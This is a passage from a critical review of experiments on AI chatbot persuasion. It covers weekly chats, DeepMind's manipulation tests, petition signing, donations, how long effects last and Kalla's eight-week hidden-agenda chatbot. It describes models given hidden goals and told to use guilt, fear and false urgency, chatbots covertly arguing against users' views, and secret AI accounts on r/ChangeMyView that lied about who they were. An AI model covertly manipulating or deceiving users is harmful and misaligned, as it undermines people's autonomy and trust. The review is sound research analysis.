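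Evidence that the network resembles real people is weaker. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 65 for the ordinary models, but another language model gave the scores. When the researchers compared its final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar beliefs, it was hardly more accurate than the ordinary models.

The network also can't show which route persuades people, because its designers decided that beforehand when they made some simulated people responsive to logic, some to emotion and some to authority. They didn't model trust built up over time or threats to identity. A simulation like this can help researchers choose which chatbots or prompts to test, but they still have to run the tests on real people. Noels and colleagues took the same view in their survey of the field, which included only studies that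 measured an outcome in humans.

### Repeated conversations in Talk2AI

Most experiments involve a single conversation. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes Talk2AI, an experiment in which 770 Italians each talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each person kept the same model and discussed the same topic throughout, which was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics.

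After each session, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. Their conviction stayed fairly stable over the four weeks, but many reported that their views had changed somewhat. Participants reported more change if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or enjoyed thinking.

The title claims more than this design can show. Everyone talked to an AI about their topic, so there was no group to show how people's answers would have changed without those conversations. Comparing the models can't show this either. Less trusting people reported less change, but that doesn't show they were impossible to persuade.

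Asking people how much they have changed is also unreliable. Moore, Goodman and colleagues note that people often answer a different question from the one asked, and a trusting, agreeable person might report more influence out of politeness. The website may also have encouraged resistance, because in the first three rounds it offered participants ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?". Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four sessions, so those who disliked talking to an AI may be missing.

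A stronger version of the study would randomly assign some people to four weeks of chats about an unrelated topic and ask everyone each week what their attitude is, rather than whether it has changed.

### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

AI developers also run persuasion experiments to decide whether a model is safe to release. They report some of the results in system cards or model cards, which they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, for example, includes a comparison of the model's persuasiveness with that of people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the more elaborate tests that Google DeepMind used for Gemini 3 Pro's model card and for the report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from advanced models.

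The tests involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group talked to a version of the model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a version that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group read one-sided information on cards. The researchers asked people about their beliefs and also asked them to do things such as sign a petition or give up part of their payment.

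A separate AI system checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of the replies from the other version. On policy, both versions were more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. If these tactics were the main route, using them more than three times as often should have made the manipulative version visibly more persuasive.

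This is evidence against judging a model's persuasive power by counting manipulative tactics, but it doesn't show that the tactics are harmless. The two versions also had different instructions about deception, which may have affected their arguments. In the investment and supplement tests, the version told to manipulate changed some beliefs more often than the other. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear whether the tactics caused the difference.

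Their measure of beliefs also loses information. They counted a "flip" when someone who disagreed with the model's goal crossed the midpoint of the scale, so a person who moved from 49 to 51 counted as persuaded, while one who moved from 10 to 45 didn't. The comparison with cards shows whether the chatbot is more persuasive than ordinary one-sided reading, which matters for safety. But the chatbot differed from the cards in wording, interactivity and probably the amount of information it gave, so the comparison can't show which of these made it more persuasive.

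Akbulut and colleagues also conclude that results from one region may not apply to another, because people in India answered differently from people in the UK and the US on nearly every measure. But this analysis pooled the conditions, so it shows only that the countries differed overall. Testing whether the chatbot's advantage over the cards also differed would require an interaction between country and condition. If the researchers spread people evenly, each country had 300 to 400 people per condition for each subject. For an outcome that about 40% of people show, such as signing a petition, they could reliably detect a difference in the chatbot's advantage between two countries only if it was at least about 15 percentage points.

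## Do the effects last, lead to action and appear in ordinary use?

Nearly all of these experiments measure what people think a few minutes after a conversation that researchers paid them to have. Suppose such a conversation raises Ben's support for the traffic charge by 8 points. He may still not sign a petition for it, and his support may have fallen back to its original level by the time the city votes. Without the payment, he might never have talked to the chatbot.

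### Getting people to sign petitions

In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether chatbots can get people to act. In each experiment, some participants talked to an AI model about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, electoral reform and facial recognition. A control group talked to an AI model about a neutral topic such as recycling. The researchers instructed the persuasive models to get people to sign without revealing that aim, and the conversations lasted seven minutes on average. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

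The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The experiments used different models, strategies and petitions, so the larger figure doesn't show that newer models are more persuasive. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation 8p more of their bonus on average. They were 11.3 points more likely to keep a donation where it was when offered the chance to switch it to another charity. The effect on effort was much smaller. People could click up to 100 times to earn the organisation more money, and the conversations added only 2.3 clicks, partly because of a single petition on child poverty.

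The researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also gained the most signatures. We would expect that pattern if people signed because the chatbot had improved their opinion of the petition. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the 95% intervals are wide (about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.78 by the standard formula), so the correlations alone can't rule out a moderate link.

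The results for factual arguments are more convincing. In the first experiment, prompts to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, but both increased signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, facts about the issue were again among the most effective at changing attitudes, but they increased signing the least.

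| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Have people plan when, where and how they will act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead people from shared values to stated intentions and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images of injustice | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
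| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have people imagine how they will feel if they do nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Show what one person's action can achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the problem | 16.2 |

About 1,000 people experienced each strategy, so the standard error of the difference between any two is at most about 2.2 points. Chance could easily explain why the combined strategy beat implementation intentions, but probably not the 7.5-point gap between the top and bottom of the table. In the second experiment, the strategies that left people feeling they had learned more, on average, also tended to have larger effects on support for the petition (a correlation of 0.85 across strategies), but not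 on signing it (−0.16).

All eight strategies worked fairly well, and all came with the same basic instruction to get a signature. Perhaps most of the effect came from a direct request by a conversation partner who had just explained the petition, and the strategy added only a little. Researchers could test this with a chatbot that describes the petition and politely asks people to sign, without any of the strategies.

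### Winning over opponents and mobilising supporters

Political campaigns try both to win over people who disagree and to mobilise people who agree but haven't acted. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues think their chatbots won over one group and mobilised another. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. The analysis was exploratory, but a check suggested that the pattern wasn't just a ceiling effect in the attitude ratings.

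Suppose a chatbot talks to Ben and Anna about a petition for the traffic charge. Ben's support rises from 30 to 45, but he is still against the charge and doesn't sign. Anna's support rises only from 90 to 91, but she had never got round to signing and now does. A chatbot that gave many facts about asthma would change Ben's attitude more, while one that helped people to act at once would be more likely to get Anna's signature. Researchers who measured only attitudes would choose the first chatbot, even though the second would collect more signatures.

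This is consistent with the average correlation of about 0.5 between attitudes and behaviour in older research, because that correlation describes differences between people, not the effect of changing one person's attitude.

In the experiments on conspiracy theories, changes in belief also did not always lead to changes in action. GPT-4o changed belief about as much when it argued for a theory as against one. But when Costello and colleagues asked people to write mock social media posts, the arguments against the theories had a large effect on the posts and the arguments for them had little. People may want to be more certain of a strange claim before they repeat it in public.

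The election experiments measured only how people said they would vote, so it is still uncertain whether chatbots change votes. David Rand, who worked on the experiments, notes in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". If mobilisation works for voting as it does for petitions, a campaign might gain more by using a chatbot to get its own supporters to the polls than by using it to argue with its opponent's supporters.

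### Giving money

The last of the experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders also measured behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, each participant chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about something non-political. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

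Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The difference of 14.7p has a 95% interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. Claude also persuaded more people to give something (by 6.0 percentage points), and those who gave donated larger amounts. The paper's abstract describes Claude as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is less certain than the difference because both effects are measured against a control group of only 341 people.

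The canvassers should have been good at this task, since their firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors. But those donors gave about £36 each on average, whereas people in the experiment could give at most £1, from a bonus they had only just received. Linch (2026) similarly argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that results for fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. The canvassers also had to type to strangers instead of speaking to them. The experiment therefore shows that AI can raise more than professionals in a text chat when little is at stake, but it doesn't show that AI would raise more than canvassers who speak to people at their doors.

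### What is left after weeks or months?

Several teams have asked people about their attitudes again later to see whether the effects last. The table lists the follow-ups to AI conversations that have a reported time and result.

| Subject of the conversation | Time until follow-up | What remained of the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories people believed | 2 months | The fall in belief persisted |
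| Prejudice against undocumented immigrants | 5 weeks | A fall of 2.6 points out of 100 |
| British political issues, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| The US presidential election | 1 month | About a third |
| British policies, with newer models | 5 to 10 months (median 10) | 14% |
| Donations to charity | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The figures for British political issues come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Rand gave the news agency AFP the American figure and a rounded British figure of about half.

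The longest follow-up is one of the most informative because it included human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone from their experiments with experts, and 2,782 people answered the policy questions a second time. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9) and may have disappeared. The researchers hadn't planned this follow-up in advance, and roughly three in ten of the original participants didn't take part. But people who had talked to an AI returned at about the same rate as people who had talked to a human, so dropout is unlikely to explain the AI's remaining 1.5-point lead.

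The follow-ups suggest that most of the fading happens early. About 40% of the effect remained after one month in *Levers*, and 14% remained after ten months in another study. If effects faded at a constant rate that left 14% after ten months, about 82% would remain after one month, twice what *Levers* found. The studies used different models and issues, so this comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people quickly lose most of a conversation's effect on their opinion and keep a small part of it for a long time.

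Coppock and colleagues found that one campaign advertisement in 2016 moved opinion of a candidate by 1.2 points, measured in the same survey in which people saw it. The 1.9-point effect is slightly larger, but it took a conversation of about 14 minutes to produce. A campaign that could choose when to talk to people would do it in the last week before the vote.

The first experiment on giving found no such lasting effect. About four and a half months later, people received another £1 and decided again, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. This isn't surprising if the conversations mainly mobilised people, since there is no obvious reason why a request to act now would work again months later.

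Counterarguments from others can also end an effect. Costello and colleagues report that after GPT-4o had persuaded people of a conspiracy theory, a later correction reversed the change. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, however, describes a lasting reduction in antisemitic conspiracy beliefs.

New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* covers two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Within days or weeks of each event, some of them talked to a chatbot that challenged their theory. The results suggest that one such conversation may make people less receptive to conspiracy theories about later events. If so, they may have learned some facts about one theory and also a way to judge others.

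### Does careful thought make the change last?

Most of chatbots' persuasive effect disappeared for policies, although Petty and Cacioppo's model gives a reason to expect it to last. The model predicts that attitude change lasts longer when people have thought hard about the arguments, and chatbots seem to persuade mostly with arguments and evidence.

One explanation is that people didn't think much about the evidence. If they were swayed by the sheer number of claims instead, Petty and Cacioppo would expect the change to fade.

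Hackenburg and colleagues point out a difficulty for this explanation. The human persuaders' messages were shorter and slower, which gave people more time to think, so if the explanation is right, the humans' effects should have lasted better than the AI's. But the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. The intervals are wide, though. Divided by the immediate effects, they run from roughly 3% to 26% for the AI and from −15% to 26% for the humans. The data are therefore weak evidence against the model, because they are also compatible with human persuasion lasting somewhat better.

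The conspiracy theory results fit the prediction better. Believers first explained their reasons and the chatbot then answered them, which probably made them think. Another possible explanation is that someone who gives up a theory about the moon landing may hear nothing more about it for two months, while someone who changes their mind about taxes will hear the other side again on the news. The conspiracy follow-up also came much earlier than the one that found 14%.

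None of these studies controlled how much people thought. Researchers could test whether careful thought makes attitude change last by having a chatbot make the same claims to everyone, but asking a random half of the participants to write a reply to each claim before seeing the next. If it does, that half should keep more of the effect several months later. They might also be less persuaded at first, because some of their replies would be objections. The researchers would therefore need to compare the share of the initial effect that remains, as well as the size of the remaining effect.

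### Eight weeks with a hidden agenda

In ordinary life, people mostly use chatbots to get something done, and a chatbot that wanted to persuade them would have to do it along the way. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. He randomly assigned them to three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
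- Another group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The last group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. When people had to choose for or against the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

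If the groups were equal in size, and assuming a correlation of about 0.78 between attitudes before and after, the standard error would be a little under 0.03 standard deviations. The hidden persuasion could then have had no effect, and an effect above about 0.09 standard deviations is unlikely. So eight weeks of hidden persuasion had at most about a quarter of the effect of one open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

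The most important question is how often the subject came up, because a small average effect could mean that the hidden chatbot was a weak persuader or that it rarely had the chance to persuade. Few people discuss any particular economic policy while asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. If the hidden chatbot was as persuasive as the open one, but only with people who raised the subject, an average effect of 0.034 would mean that about 9% of people did so (0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 0.09). If everyone raised it, the same average would mean that the hidden arguments were about a tenth as persuasive as the open conversation.

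Researchers can separate these cases by comparing people who raised the subject with the hidden persuader to people who raised it with the ordinary chatbot. This comparison is fair if the two chatbots behaved identically until the subject came up, because then the hidden persuasion can't have influenced who raised it. Comparing everyone who raised the subject with everyone who didn't would be misleading, since people who ask about economic policy differ from people who don't.

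Experiments in which the user's task is also the subject of the persuasion support the first explanation. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot, which secretly promoted books, influenced people's choices, but everyone in that study had come to choose a book, so the chatbot always had an opportunity to persuade them. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports a similar result for a budget task. A chatbot that concealed its aim moved people towards higher defence spending when it stressed economic stability and national strength, although people with very strong views often resisted or moved the other way.

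The hidden persuader also had to fit its arguments into the answer to another question, which probably left room for fewer facts than a conversation devoted to the policy. Hiding its aim should not itself have been a handicap, so openness can't explain why the open conversation worked ten times better. In one version of the conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told believers in advance that the AI would try to persuade them that their theory was false, and this did not noticeably weaken the effect. When a campaign's chatbot disclosed its instructions, persuasion fell by half.

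Fading may explain part of the difference. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, while some of the hidden arguments came near the beginning, so their effects had time to fade. If the 0.36 fades like the effects in other studies, about 0.14 would be left after a month and 0.05 after ten months. By then, the open conversation would have hardly any more effect than the hidden arguments.

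### Is attention scarcer than skill?

Kalla's result supports an argument several researchers had already made, that a persuader's main problem is getting people to listen. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure, where participants have to take part in the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps, in which people must first receive a message and then accept it.

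The average effect of campaign texts depends heavily on how many people reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent more than 3 million messages before the 2026 midterm elections, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 messages. If each message went to a different person, and each conversation was as persuasive as the AI in the experiments with experts (12.9 points), the average effect on everyone who got a message would be 0.012 × 12.9, or about 0.15 points. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise this to 0.3 points, while getting 10% of people to reply would raise it to 1.3.

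The firm probably sent some people several messages, so the share who replied may be higher than 1.2%. But people who answer a campaign's text by choice may send only a line or two, whereas participants in the experiments were paid for a median of 14 minutes of attention.

The expense of reaching people also reduces AI's cost advantage. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that AI costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The estimate may be out of date, however. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found AI and human persuasion about equally effective in an experiment with 5,267 people, but their chatbots ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* Newer models have beaten professional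 canvassers, so each conversation may now be more persuasive, although starting one costs as much as before.

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues add that most people will still consume little political news even if AI use becomes widespread. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that because every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-persuade experts, the models' influence should be visible somewhere, but he finds no evidence of it. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is, overall, more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than an ordinary professional.

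The midterm elections of November 2026 seem to fit this view. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, advertisers spent over $187 million on nearly 300 AI-generated ads, mostly sponsored by Republicans, and the Democrats won by a landslide. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X attracted attention mainly from their own circles. But an election has no control group, so nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. The ads and accounts also relied on videos and posts rather than conversations, and a well-run covert operation might not have been discovered yet.

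Exposure is a much smaller problem where people come looking for an argument. The secret AI accounts that Jaidka and Ahmed studied on r/ChangeMyView easily found an audience. Linch cites a report that placed these accounts in the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds. The accounts lied freely about who they were, and the forum attracts unusually open-minded people, so the figure is weak evidence of how well an honest chatbot would do elsewhere. But it is evidence against the idea that AI persuasion works only on paid participants.

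### What could make exposure easier?

People also ask chatbots political questions on their own initiative. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans ask them about elections, and that chatbots have given wrong information about voting and recommended candidates. Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟* describes a Rutgers University study of 3.9 million conversations by about 74,000 Americans. In conversations about politics, law and government, people objected to an answer 1.6% of the time and asked for evidence 0.22% of the time. Most of those answers may have been correct, so this doesn't prove that users are gullible, but a deliberately biased answer would meet little resistance.

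A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to pay to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. McQue cites a survey in which about half of American adults, or roughly 130 million people, said they use chatbots. If hidden persuasion changed the minds of 1% of them about a policy, as in Kalla's estimate, that would be 1.3 million people. The true effect may be zero, and a company would have to keep its instructions to the model secret. But with so many users, even a very small effect could matter in a close vote. Kalla's chatbot waited for users to bring up the subject, but a developer could make its model bring it up first.

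Repeated conversations could make up for fading effects. Suppose Ben has one persuasive conversation a month, each adds 12.9 points, and 40% of any change is left a month later. After many months, his support would be 12.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points higher just after each conversation and 8.6 points higher just before the next. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which is doubtful once the chatbot has used its best facts. Ben might also get tired of the subject. We can't tell from Talk2AI's four weekly conversations whether effects accumulate, because the experiment had no control group.

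Companionship could also make a chatbot more persuasive. In the Rutgers study, 22% of analysable conversations were about health, and 20% of those, or roughly one conversation in 23 overall, were about emotional support. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the recipient knows. They give this as a reason AI might not beat a trusted friend, but the same effect would help a chatbot that had become one. No experiment has measured whether a chatbot can more easily persuade people who have confided in it for months.

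*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes the argument furthest. It describes a future in which AI systems write most of what people read and also influence their friends and allies, so people couldn't protect themselves by avoiding AI. This is speculation about systems much more widespread than today's. Kalla's experiment doesn't bear on it, because participants could still get their news and opinions from other people.

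Researchers could test the nearer possibilities by extending Kalla's design to a longer period and more exposure. They could randomly decide whether a chatbot waits for a policy to come up or raises it once a week, and whether it acts as a companion or only as an assistant. They would need to measure attitudes every month and again well after the last conversation. Since the experiment would deliberately mislead people who might be lonely, the researchers would have to choose a harmless policy and tell everyone the truth afterwards.
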